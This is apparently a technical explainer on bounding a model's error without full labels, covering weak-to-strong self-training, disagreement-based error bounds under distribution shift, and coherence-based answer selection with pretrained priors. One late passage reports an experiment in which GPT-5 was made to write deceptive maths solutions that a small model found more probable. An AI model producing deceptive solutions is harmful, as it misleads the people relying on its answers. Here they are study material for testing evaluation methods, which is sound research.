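The contradiction disappears once V shrinks to 2.5% of inputs, which is the teacher's error divided by c − 1. The inputs in V's neighbourhood that the teacher labels correctly may then make up as little as 2.5% of all inputs. The student corrects the teacher on another 7.5%, so their total disagreement can be exactly 10%. The student and teacher can therefore both be wrong on at most 2.5% of inputs. Since at least 7.5 points of the disagreement are corrections, the student can be wrong where the teacher is right on at most another 2.5%. The student's total error is at most 5%, half the teacher's.

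### The objective and its guarantee

Without assuming perfect consistency or a particular rate of disagreement, Wei and colleagues bound the error of every classifier G:

$$\text{error}(G) \;\le\; \frac{c+1}{c-1}\,\text{disagreement}(G,\text{teacher}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G) - \text{teacher error}$$

The teacher's error must be below one third in every class, and sets whose size is at most its highest per-class error must expand by a factor of more than 3. In the formula, c is the smaller of that factor and 1 divided by the highest per-class error.

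The developer may not know the teacher's error, but it is the same for every G, so minimising the first two terms minimises the whole bound. The bound holds for every classifier, so it still holds for the one that optimisation produces.

The final guarantee comes from comparing the best student with the truth. The true labelling disagrees with the teacher on exactly the teacher's mistakes, and its consistency penalty is at most μ. The classifier that minimises the objective must score at least as well, so

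$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{teacher error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

With c = 5, a teacher error of 10% and μ = 1%, the bound is 5% + 2.5% = 7.5%. The objective weights disagreement by 1.5 and inconsistency by 2.5. Before subtracting the teacher's error, the true labelling therefore scores at most 15% + 2.5% = 17.5%. A copy of the teacher has no disagreement, but the inequality implies that it is inconsistent on at least 8% of inputs, so it scores at least 20%, which is worse than the true labelling.

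The weights depend on c, which a developer usually doesn't know. Their ratio, 2c/(c + 1), lies between 1.5 and 2 for every c above 3, so a wrong guess changes the training objective only modestly, but it changes the guarantee much more. The guarantee still holds if the guess is below the true value, since data that expand by a factor of 5 also expand by a factor of 4.

### Weaker teachers and smaller neighbourhoods

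These are the bounds for several teachers and expansion factors, with μ = 1% and a teacher whose error is the same in every class:

| Teacher's error | Expansion factor of the data | c in the formula | Bound on student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 | 7.5% |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 5 | 3.33 | 28.6% |
| 33% | 5 | 3.03 | 35.5% |
| 10% | 4 | 4 | 9.3% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 10.8% |

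A weak teacher loosens the bound in two ways. Its error enters the bound directly, and an error above 20% also lowers c, because a set that holds more than 20% of a class can't expand fivefold. When the teacher's error passes about 31%, the bound is higher than that error and no longer guarantees an improvement. The theorem stops applying when the error reaches one third. For the teacher with a 10% error, the guaranteed improvement disappears when c falls to 3.75.

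The condition applies to the class where the teacher's error rate is highest, so a low average error isn't enough. A teacher that is wrong on 10% of all inputs fails the condition if all its mistakes are in a class that makes up a quarter of the data, because its error rate in that class is 40%.

Wei and colleagues also analyse training without a teacher, where the classifier minimises the consistency penalty but must use every class often enough. Their result requires sets of up to half a class to expand, but only by a factor c above 1. With c = 1.5 and μ = 1%, the error is at most 3%, provided that the smallest class makes up more than 4% of the data. Such a classifier can recover the groups, but somebody still has to identify which class each group represents.

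### Why clustered mistakes are harder to correct

Suppose the inputs of one class lie evenly along a line 100 units long. B(x) reaches half a unit to either side of x, so inputs up to one unit apart are neighbours. The teacher mislabels 10 units in total. If the mistakes form 20 half-unit stretches far apart, each stretch has a neighbourhood 2.5 units long, and together the neighbourhoods cover 50 units, five times the total length of the mistakes. If the mistakes form a single stretch, its neighbourhood is 12 units long, only 1.2 times the length of the mistakes, and the inputs in the middle have no correctly labelled neighbours.

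With the weights of 1.5 and 2.5, the true labelling scores 15% in both cases. A student that copies the scattered mistakes is inconsistent on 30% of the inputs and scores 75%. A student that copies the single stretch of mistakes is inconsistent only within half a unit of the stretch's two ends, on 2% of the inputs, and scores 5%. In this second case, training on the objective would favour copying the mistakes over the true labelling.

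The main theorem doesn't apply to this line, because it requires every small set to expand, wherever the teacher's mistakes are. A version in the paper's appendix requires only subsets of the teacher's mistakes to expand. That condition holds when the mistakes are scattered but not when they form a single stretch.

Mistakes with a common cause are likely to occur on similar inputs. For instance, a grader that misjudges every proof by induction will also misjudge reworded copies of those proofs, so the consistency penalty won't reveal the problem.

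### Checking expansion on images

Neighbourhoods grow much faster in many dimensions than on a line. Wei and colleagues show this for a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with a variance of 1/d in each. Changes of size 1/(2√d) give an expansion factor of 1.5 for sets of up to half the class, and changes three times as large give a factor of 6 for sets of up to 16%. In 10,000 dimensions the larger change is 0.015, while two random inputs typically lie about 1.4 apart. Training examples are therefore almost never neighbours, so comparing them can't show whether the whole distribution expands.

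To get round this, the researchers searched among all the images that BigGAN, an image-generating network, can produce. They first trained a classifier to recognise ten broad classes, such as dogs, cars and fruit, and it mislabelled 6.3% of images. Then, for each of 200 generated images per class, they looked for a similar image that the classifier mislabels. For 20% of the generated images, they found one within a distance at which the two images looked very similar. The neighbourhood of the mistakes was therefore about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes itself.

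This supports the assumption only weakly. The theorem requires every small set to expand, but the search measured only one set, the classifier's mistakes as a whole. An expansion factor of 3.2 is also barely enough, because it would bound the student's error at 5.7% plus 2.9μ, and a μ above about 0.2% would cancel the guaranteed gain.

Self-training with a consistency penalty did better, reducing the error to 4.3%. The new classifier also correctly labelled 67% of the mislabelled neighbours the search had found, excluding those almost identical to their starting image. It corrected more of the neighbours closer to their starting image, as expected from the argument about neighbours.

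Wei and colleagues tested a consistency penalty on six pairs of image datasets. In each pair, a teacher trained on one labelled dataset produced pseudolabels for the other. Adding the penalty raised the student's accuracy in all six pairs, by 0.3 to 19 percentage points. In three of the pairs the teacher was wrong on more than 40% of the new images, so the theorem didn't apply. One of those three still had the largest gain, from 60.7% to 79.8%. These figures come from single runs, and the researchers tuned the settings on labelled validation data.

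The penalty in these experiments was also an approximation. The worst change in B(x) is too hard to find exactly when the model is a neural network, so the method takes one step in a direction that strongly alters the model's output. This step can miss inconsistencies, which could make a bound computed from the measured penalty too low.

### Inputs the teacher leaves unlabelled

Some teachers label only the inputs they can handle. Wei and colleagues' theorem would apply to such a teacher if the missing labels were counted as mistakes, but the teacher would then have to label more than two thirds of every class. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) proved bounds that hold whatever fraction of the inputs the teacher labels. They also relaxed the consistency requirement, so that the student only has to give most inputs the same answer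 as most of their neighbours.

Their expansion factor c compares shares of two groups, so its values are much smaller than Wei and colleagues'. Suppose the student is right on a large enough share s of the inputs that the teacher labels correctly. Those inputs must then have neighbours among at least a share cs of the mislabelled ones, and a consistent student will be right on those neighbours too. Within one class, let α be the teacher's error on the inputs it labels, and d the student's disagreement with it there. For a perfectly consistent student,

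$$\text{student error on labelled inputs} \;\le\; d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

as long as d is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. When c is close to zero, this is the simple bound of disagreement plus the teacher's error. When c is above two thirds, the teacher's error lowers the bound instead of raising it. Inconsistent inputs add a further term.

When a consistent student gets an unlabelled input wrong, it also gets any correctly labelled neighbours wrong, and so disagrees with the teacher on them. With c now describing expansion from unlabelled to correctly labelled inputs, the student's error on the unlabelled ones is at most d/(c(1 − α)), unless its set of mistakes there is very small. With d and α both 10% and c = 0.5, this is 22%. A sharper version also assumes that the unlabelled inputs the student gets right have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones. A good student must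 then disagree with the teacher on some of the teacher's mistakes. That part of the disagreement no longer counts against the student, so the bound falls to 12.5%.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. It labelled only 6% of the reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that converts text into vectors. Each review's neighbours were paraphrases of it. If a hostile review called a film an "incredible burden", the teacher labelled it positive. To find a correctly labelled neighbour, the researchers used a paraphrasing model to remove "incredible" and then GPT-4 to add "horrible".

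The student's errors are the highest from five training runs:

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, unlabelled | no labels | 37% | 16% |
| Positive, unlabelled | no labels | 33% | 29% |

The bounds correctly distinguished the class where the student improved on its teacher from the one where it didn't. The student's overall accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels. A student that saw only which words each review contained learned the teacher's rule exactly, and its accuracy was 50.1%, about the same as guessing.

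The bounds in the table leave out the term for inconsistent inputs, so they are lower than the full theorem would give. The expansion factors used to compute them are also optimistic. Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample is enough to check for expansion, because only the sets that the student's class of functions can produce have to expand. But finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable, so they used the lowest value from the five trained students, which may be higher than the true minimum. They also needed the true labels to tell which of the teacher's labels were wrong. A developer without true labels would have to assume a value for c.

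On the same reviews, they checked the condition that Wei and colleagues' theorem depends on, in the version that covers only the teacher's mistakes. Under this condition, any sizeable set of mistakes that the student repeats must have a larger set of correctly labelled neighbours. For negative reviews, the set of neighbours was about 1.4 times as large as the set of mistakes in the worst case measured. For positive reviews, it was only about 0.65 times as large, so the theorem doesn't apply to that class, at least with paraphrases as neighbours.

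## Bounding error on new, unlabelled data by searching for disagreement

The expansion assumption is hard to check because it concerns the whole distribution of inputs. A developer who has labelled data from an earlier source can start from a different assumption. Suppose a developer has tested a proof-grading model on proofs that mathematicians have checked, and now wants to use it on the proofs without a Lean version. The model's error on the checked proofs is easy to measure. Its error on the new proofs may be much higher, since they may be longer or come from other fields, but the developer can't measure it without labels.

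If the new proofs came from the same distribution as the old ones, it would be enough to bound the model's error by its rate of disagreement with a reference model plus the reference model's own error. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) do this by training a reference model whose error they can bound tightly, then measuring how often the model of interest disagrees with it on unlabelled data. When the distribution changes, the bound on the reference model's error no longer holds.

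### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dealt with the change by adding a term for how much the two datasets differ. Their bound covers every classifier h in a chosen set, such as all linear classifiers on some features. Write d_old(g, g′) for the rate at which two classifiers disagree on the old data, and d_new(g, g′) for the rate on the new data. Then

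$$\text{new error}(h) \;\le\; \text{old error}(h) + D + \lambda, \qquad D = \max_{g,\,g'} \left|d_{\text{new}}(g,g') - d_{\text{old}}(g,g')\right|$$

Here h\* is the best joint classifier, the member of the set with the smallest sum of errors on the old and new data, and λ is that sum.

The proof starts from the simple bound on the new data, with h\* as the reference model. The disagreement between h and h\* is at most D higher on the new data than on the old data. On the old data, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their errors. The error of h on the new data is therefore at most its error on the old data plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of h\*'s errors on the old and new data. If h is wrong on 5% of the old proofs, D is 10% and λ is 3%, then h is wrong on at most 18% of the new proofs.

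Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate D, but λ includes an error on the new data, which the developer can't measure. The theory therefore assumes that some classifier does well on both datasets, which would make λ small.

D is also a problem because it is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, including pairs unrelated to h. If some pair disagrees on every new input and on no old one, D is 100%, however accurate h is. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that D is often intractable to compute and usually makes the bound vacuous.

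### Training features to look alike

Domain-adversarial training is designed to make the first two terms small. A network converts each input into features. One classifier learns to use these features to predict the old data's labels, and a second, the domain classifier, learns to use them to predict whether an input is old or new. Training adjusts the features so that the first classifier succeeds and the second fails. If no classifier can tell the datasets apart, D is small.

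The third term also depends on the features, and training can raise it without any visible sign. Suppose half of the old proofs are wrong but only a tenth of the new ones are, and training has given the features the same distribution in both sets. Any classifier that uses only these features then rejects the same share of old and new proofs. If it makes no mistakes on the old proofs, it rejects half of the new ones, so at least 40% of the new proofs are correct but rejected.

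The developer sees that the old error and D are both zero. But λ is at least 40%, because no classifier using these features can reject the right share of both sets. A classifier using the original inputs might have graded both sets almost perfectly. If so, λ was close to zero before training removed the information that classifier needed.

### Replacing the true labels with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg bound the error of one trained classifier h, so they don't need a maximum over all pairs. They define the disagreement discrepancy between h and another classifier g as

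$$\Delta(h,g) = d_{\text{new}}(h,g) - d_{\text{old}}(h,g)$$

If g is the true labelling, disagreeing with g means being wrong, so the new error of h is exactly its old error plus Δ(h, truth). The true labelling of the new data is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a substitute, the critic, to agree with h on the old data and disagree with it on the new data. They then assume that

$$\Delta(h,\text{truth}) \;\le\; \Delta(h,\text{critic})$$

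The critic is a linear classifier on the network's features or on its final class scores, so it can't represent every labelling. They still expect it to reach a large enough discrepancy, because training searches for a critic that disagrees with h as much as possible, whereas nobody chose the true labelling to make h fail.

The bound has three terms. With n_old labelled old examples and n_new unlabelled new ones, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

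$$\text{new error}(h) \;\le\; \text{old error}(h) + \Delta(h,\text{critic}) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{old}}+4n_{\text{new}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{old}}\,n_{\text{new}}}}$$

The developer measures the first two terms on held-out examples, and the third allows for chance in those samples. The third term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to differ from its expected value. The factor of 4 appears because an old example affects both the measured error and the measured disagreement, which doubles the range over which it can move the total.

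Suppose there are 5,000 held-out examples each of old and new proofs, and δ is 1%. The model is wrong on 6% of the old proofs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old proofs and 23% of the new ones. The discrepancy is 21 points and the sampling term is 4.8, so the bound is 31.8%. If the best critic's discrepancy were only 3 points, the bound would be 13.8%. A low value means the search found no simple labelling that roughly fits the old data and under which the model would do much worse on the new data.

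In one of Rosenfeld and Garg's illustrations, a linear classifier separates squares from circles perfectly on the old data. The earlier bound is vacuous because a combination of classifiers can separate all the old points from all the new ones. But a linear classifier that fits the old points can disagree with the trained one on at most about half of the new points, so the critic gives a bound of about 50%.

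The assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from random variation in the samples. The proof therefore can't make anyone more confident in the bound than in the assumption. The proof is still useful because the assumption is a simple statement about what a critic can do, so a developer can reason about when it is likely to fail.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets, including everyday objects, satellite photographs and tumour images. The new data differed from the old in, for example, the hospital, the year or the style of picture. They trained the classifiers with five methods, two of them domain-adversarial, and set δ to 1%.

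For comparison, they included thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on the old data, then uses the share of new inputs above that threshold as its estimate of accuracy on the new data. In the table, a method "held" if it did not overstate the model's accuracy, and the gap is the average difference between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points.

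| Method | Held, other training | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on all features | 100% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Critic on final scores | 98.9% | 15 | 75% | 9 |
| Critic on final scores, no sampling term | 76% | 8 | 42% | 6 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30% | 7 | 18% | 8 |

With the other training methods, the critic on final scores failed about as often as δ permits, and when it failed, it overstated the accuracy by only 0.1 points on average. Thresholded confidence gave closer estimates on average but overstated the accuracy in most cases. With a safety margin tuned on the other datasets, it avoided overstating the accuracy in 94% of cases, but its average gap grew to 15 points, the same as the critic's. In the remaining cases, it still overstated the accuracy by almost 9 points.

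Part of the critic's gap comes from small samples. Some test sets had only 68 new images, and at that size the sampling term alone is at least 18 points, no matter how many old images there are.

Once they had the new labels, Rosenfeld and Garg also checked the assumption itself. They tested the cases without domain-adversarial training that had at least 500 new examples, using a test with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation. The test confirmed the assumption in 56% of these cases for the critic on all features and in 26% for the critic on final scores. The other cases were inconclusive.

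### Why training against the bound can make it false

The failures after domain-adversarial training occur because that training limits how large a critic's discrepancy can be. Any critic can serve as a domain classifier by labelling an input "old" where it agrees with the model and "new" where it disagrees. On equal numbers of old and new inputs, its accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the critic's discrepancy, so a discrepancy of 40 points gives 70% accuracy. Domain-adversarial training changes the features until domain classifiers do little better than chance. If none can exceed 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points.

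When the features have the same distribution in both sets, as in the example of the proofs, every critic has a discrepancy of zero. The bound then equals the sampling term, even though the model is wrong on at least 40% of the new proofs. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, prove a more general version of the bound that includes λ as a separate term. Estimating λ would require labels for the new data, so they set it to zero by assuming that one labelling is right for both datasets. In the example, λ on the trained features accounts for the 40 points of error that the bound misses.

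The critic's bound is therefore better for evaluating a finished model than for training one. Training the features to minimise the bound would be roughly equivalent to domain-adversarial training, and could produce a low bound but a high true error.

### Losses that miss disagreement

Even with good features, the critic's training may not find the largest discrepancy. Disagreement rates, like error rates, have to be replaced with smooth losses for training. On the old data, Rosenfeld and Garg use cross-entropy, with the model's answers as the labels. On the new data, they use a disagreement loss, ln(1 + e^(s − s̄)), where s is the critic's score for the model's answer and s̄ is its average score for the other answers.

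In December 2025, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* showed that this combination is inconsistent when there are more than two possible answers. Even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, minimising the loss may not maximise the discrepancy.

To see why, let r be how common an input is in the old data divided by how common it is in the new data. Disagreeing on that input raises the discrepancy if r is below 1 and lowers it if r is above 1, so the ideal critic switches at r = 1. The trained critic switches where its scores for all K answers are equal. At that point cross-entropy pushes the score for the model's answer up with a strength of r(K − 1)/K, and the disagreement loss pushes it down with a strength of 1/2. The two balance at

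$$r = \frac{K}{2K-2}$$

For two answers this is 1, as it should be, so a grader that only accepts or rejects proofs is unaffected. For ten answers it is 0.56, so a critic that minimises the loss agrees with the model on inputs with r between 0.56 and 1, where it should disagree. Suppose a group of similar inputs, all with the same r, makes up 10% of the new data and 6% of the old, so r is 0.6. The ideal critic would gain 4 points of discrepancy by disagreeing on this group, but the trained critic agrees and gains none, so the bound is 4 points too low. With ten answers the shortfall could in theory approach 44 points. The resulting bound is too tight and may be false.

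The paper proposes a different disagreement loss, −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives the model's answer. The combination of this loss with cross-entropy is smallest at p = r/(1 + r), which is below one half when r is below 1. The paper claims that this makes the combination consistent for any number of answers.

The claim is right for two answers, because the other answer then has more than half the probability. It doesn't follow for more than two, because the loss doesn't depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability. With four answers and r = 0.8, the best p is 0.44. If the critic divides the rest evenly, each of the other answers gets 0.19, and the critic still agrees with the model where it should disagree. This may matter little in practice, because while p is above its best value, training raises the other answers' probabilities in proportion to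 their current values, so the leading alternative gains most.

The experiments do favour the new loss. The researchers repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's tests on 130 combinations of model and dataset, and the new loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. They also compared three losses under their attack on the bound, which alters some of the new images. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases with no images altered, and in all cases with half of them altered.

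It also improved a test that uses a critic to detect harmful changes in data. With only ten new patients, on heart-disease records with five levels of severity, the test's score for separating harmful changes from harmless ones rose from 0.82 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A larger discrepancy raises the bound, so the new loss makes it safer but looser. With either loss, the bound still failed more often than permitted for small values of δ. This may be partly because the 130 combinations include domain-adversarial models.

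A developer doesn't have to choose one loss in advance. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest training critics with more than one loss, then using part of the held-out data to pick the critic with the largest discrepancy and the rest to measure that critic's discrepancy.

Mishra and Liu change the critic in the opposite direction. The critic's two losses conflict where old and new inputs overlap, which they argue makes it disagree more than necessary. They therefore use a domain classifier to give less weight to new inputs that look like old ones. This further assumes that, within the overlap, the model makes mistakes no more often on the new data than on the old. For critics on final scores, without domain-adversarial training, the average gap fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of cases in which the bound held also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%. With δ at 1%, that is too many failures for a guarantee,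 though the result may still be useful as an estimate.

### Weak classifiers and poor features

The critic's reference model is the classifier under test. If that classifier is weak, its error on the old data directly raises the bound. For a grader that is wrong on 40% of the old proofs, the bound reaches 100% and becomes vacuous once the critic reaches a discrepancy of 60 points. The assumption is then certain to hold, because the grader's error can't rise by more than 60 points.

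Poor features are more dangerous here than a weak teacher is in Wei and colleagues' method, where the bound rises until it is useless. The critic can use only what the features contain. If they leave out relevant differences between old and new inputs, the critic cannot disagree on one without disagreeing on the other, so the measured discrepancy and the bound both fall even though the model is no more accurate.

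Rosenfeld and Garg showed this by compressing the features. They kept the directions in which the features vary most, and reduced the number kept from all of them to 1/128. The bounds became lower as fewer directions were kept, and were eventually false for a large fraction of the datasets. The classifier's final scores are also a compressed version of its features, but they gave tighter bounds that almost always held. The classifiers in these tests had learned their task on the old data, and a poorly trained classifier's scores may leave out more of what the critic needs.

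The critic's training gives some warning. The critic quickly reaches its highest agreement with the model on the old data when the features are rich, but gets there slowly and with setbacks when they are heavily compressed. Rosenfeld and Garg score this by dividing the highest agreement by the total of all the rises and falls on the way there. A steady climb scores 1, and an uneven one scores less.

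The score needs no new labels, and in their tests it was roughly proportional to how far the bound lay above or below the true error. Discarding bounds with low scores gave closer estimates than using the final scores alone, but led to some additional failures. The relationship is an empirical observation on these image datasets, so a high score doesn't prove that the critic has found enough disagreement.

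## Choosing the answers a pretrained model finds most probable together

The critic's bound needs a classifier that already works on labelled data from an earlier source. A developer without one may still have a pretrained language model. For a new proof, such a model assigns probabilities to "correct" and "wrong", and these probabilities change when the prompt also contains grades for other proofs. Qiu and colleagues use a pretrained model as the reference model, which they call the prior. Their method searches for the complete set of answers that is most probable together under the prior, instead of the most probable answer to each question separately.

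### Coherence and description length

Coherence is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the prior gives to a whole set of answers. To compute it, a developer puts the questions in some order, finds the probability of each answer given all the earlier ones, and adds up the logarithms:

$$\text{coherence} = \sum_{n} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

The theory requires the total to be the same for every order. Exact Bayesian inference meets this condition, but a language model with the earlier answers in its prompt meets it only approximately.

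In Qiu and colleagues' example, the two questions are which sauce a person uses on burgers and which on French fries. The prior gives mayonnaise on both a probability of 0.3. It gives 0.175 to each of the four pairs that combine mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on only one of the two has almost no probability. When each question is considered separately, mustard is more probable than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 compared with 0.3), and ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the most probable pair is mayonnaise on both, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard and ketchup.

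The example also shows that the most coherent answers aren't always the most accurate. If the prior's probabilities are right, the mayonnaise pair is the most likely to be right on both questions, but only 30% of its answers are right on average, compared with 35% for mustard and ketchup.

Negated coherence is a description length, because an efficient code can store a message of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits. A set of answers has a shorter description when the answers make one another more predictable. For example, 10,000 proof grades take 10,000 bits if the prior assigns each grade a probability of one half, and 1,520 bits if it assigns each one 0.9.

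### Accuracy minus a penalty for length

A short set of answers can still be false, so the objective also uses labels. The developer draws N of the questions at random, obtains their correct answers, and chooses the set of answers that maximises

$$\text{accuracy on the labelled questions} - \sqrt{\frac{2L + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here L is the description length of the whole set, including the answers to the unlabelled questions.

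Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every set's accuracy on all the questions is within this penalty of its accuracy on the labelled ones. Each set's share of δ is proportional to its probability under the prior, so the theorem holds even for the set that the search finds. The developer must fix the prior before drawing the labelled questions. The theorem would not hold if the developer fine-tuned the prior on those labels and then used them again to measure accuracy.

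A second result turns this into a guarantee for the chosen set:

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = 2L^* + \log_2 e$$

L\* is the description length of the correct answers. It appears because the correct answers are one of the candidate sets. Their labelled accuracy is 100%, so their score is 1 minus their penalty, and the chosen set must score at least as well. By the theorem, the chosen set's true accuracy is at least its score. This argument gives a better bound than the published one, which subtracts the correct answers' penalty twice instead of once.

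### The bound for 10,000 questions

If there are 10,000 questions and 2,000 labels, δ is 0.05, and each correct answer takes 0.01 bits, then L\* is 100 bits and G is about 201. The published bound is then 1 − √((403 + 8.6)/2,000), or about 55%.

The table compares it with the bound that subtracts the penalty once, and with a textbook version that counts the description length once instead of twice and uses natural logarithms.

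| Bits per correct answer | Probability of each | Published bound | Penalty subtracted once | Textbook version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 55% | 77% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 0.966 | −0.3% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.152 | 0.90 | −75% | 13% | 49% |

At a probability of 0.9, the published bound is vacuous. The 13% in the next column is also useless, because copying out the labelled answers would get about 18% of the questions right (20% if random draws never repeated a question). Yet a prior that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 could get them all right by answering the questions in order and always choosing the most probable answer.

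The bound is this loose because it depends on the total number of bits. The published version exceeds zero only if the correct answers take a total of less than about a quarter of a bit for each label, which is 497 bits for 2,000 labels. Unlabelled questions weaken the guarantee because they add bits but no labels. With 50,000 questions at 0.01 bits each, the total is 500 bits and the bound is vacuous again.

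### What makes a prior the best one

The guarantee is stronger when the prior gives the correct answers more probability. A further theorem makes this general. Let Q be any distribution over sets of answers, H(Q) its entropy and P the prior. For very small δ, approximately,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{accuracy}] - \sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}} - \sqrt{\frac{2}{N\log_2(1/\delta)}}\,\big(H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big)$$

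The published statement adds H(Q) where the proof subtracts it, but the sign doesn't affect the choice of prior because only the KL term depends on P. If Q is the distribution that generated the correct answers, the best prior is the one with the smallest KL divergence from it. Qiu and colleagues make the plausible argument, which is not part of the proof, that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available in practice because it learned from the largest sample.

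"Optimal" means that such a prior maximises this lower bound. Qiu and colleagues point out that anyone could subtract another term from a valid bound and call whatever maximises the modified bound optimal for it. A method with the best worst case can also do worse than others on typical problems, and they haven't compared their method with other regularisers.

The theorem also requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length. In the 100-bit example, a developer might set log₂(1/δ) to 1,000. With 2,000 labels, the first square root is already 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem can be informative only when the labels far outnumber the bits in the description.

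### Maximising coherence without labels

With no labels, N is zero and none of these bounds says anything. Yet the best-known methods use no labels for the task at hand and simply maximise coherence. Qiu and colleagues explain this by treating the prior's own training data as the labels. Write U for the answers to the unlabelled questions and V for the known answers that the prior learned from. Then

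$$\log_2 P(U \mid V) + \log_2 P(V) = \log_2 P(U) + \log_2 P(V \mid U)$$

Because P(V) doesn't depend on the choice of U, maximising the coherence of U under the trained prior is the same as maximising its coherence under an untrained prior plus a reward for making the known answers predictable. This resembles the objective with labels, except that it uses a log-probability instead of accuracy and has no square root over the length.

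Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the two objectives nevertheless become equivalent if the developer uses the right number of unlabelled questions:

$$\text{unlabelled questions} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{b^2}{r\,e^2}\cdot N$$

N is the number of known answers, b the average bits each takes given U, e the error rate on them, and r the average bits per unlabelled answer under the untrained prior. With N = 2,000, b = 0.3, e = 10% and r = 1, the recommended number of unlabelled questions is 4,500, and it rises to 18,000 if the error rate is 5%. The values of b, e and r depend on the best set of answers, which the developer is still looking for, and nobody knows how many examples in a pretraining corpus count as known answers for a given task.

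The argument for the conjecture also has a gap. The paper finds the number of questions at which both objectives have zero slope at the same value of r, but a point of zero slope can be a minimum. Suppose accuracy on the known answers rises in proportion to rᵖ. Under the paper's approximations, both objectives reach their maximum at the same r if p is below one half, but if p is between one half and 1, the value of r that maximises coherence minimises the objective with labels. The paper assumes diminishing returns, which allows either case. The paper calls the argument heuristic, and no experiment has tested the formula.

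### Searching for coherent answers

Even 100 yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, far too many to compare. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard technique that changes one answer at a time. Each step picks a question at random and puts the current answers to all the others in the prompt. It then raises the model's probabilities for the possible answers to a power β, rescales them to add up to 1, and samples a new answer. After enough steps, each set turns up in proportion to its prior probability raised to the power β. In the sauce example, the mayonnaise pair turns up 30% of the time at β = 1 and 68% at β = 4.

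A larger β also makes the search more likely to get stuck. Suppose each pair with mayonnaise on only one food has a probability of 0.001. To get from mustard and ketchup to the mayonnaise pair, the sampler must pass through one of these pairs. When it resamples the burger sauce, it chooses mayonnaise about once in 350 tries at β = 1, but about once in two billion at β = 4. The proof of convergence doesn't limit how long the search takes.

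The researchers tested a faster version, which resamples many answers per round, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. They gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 100 questions and ran 40 rounds, repeating this with 100 random seeds. Accuracy on 200 questions not used in the search rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with its own prompting method, so the search probably recovered an ability the model already had. The results on the 100 search questions are less clear, because two experiments that the paper describes as having the same set-up ended at 36% and 45% with the strongest resampling.

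In early runs, too much optimisation sometimes made the search collapse onto a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers drew half of each round's samples using only the initial context. They also tested prolonged optimisation by running 2,048 rounds with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until the model explained photosynthesis in the language of spiritual comfort. The researchers call this set-up lightly cherry-picked, but it shows that answers can become more predictable from one another by sharing a tone. They recommend stopping early or lowering β when accuracy starts to fall, but a developer needs labels to detect this.

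Two further experiments tested whether more coherent answers are more likely to be true. In the first, GPT-5 wrote honest and deceptive solutions to groups of about five related maths problems. A prior with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. Scoring a group together raised the log-probability of the honest solutions more. But coherence includes the sum of the separate log-probabilities as well as this gain, so maximising it could still select the deceptive solutions.

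The second experiment compared priors from the Qwen3 family. For eight chat models, the researchers correlated the description length of each model's answers with its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. As the priors grew larger, the correlation between shorter descriptions and higher ratings strengthened most for purely pretrained priors, less for priors trained to reason, and least for priors trained on human preferences. This agrees with the theorem, under which a prior close to the data is better. But the experiment covered only eight models, and votes measure which answers people prefer, which may not be the true ones.

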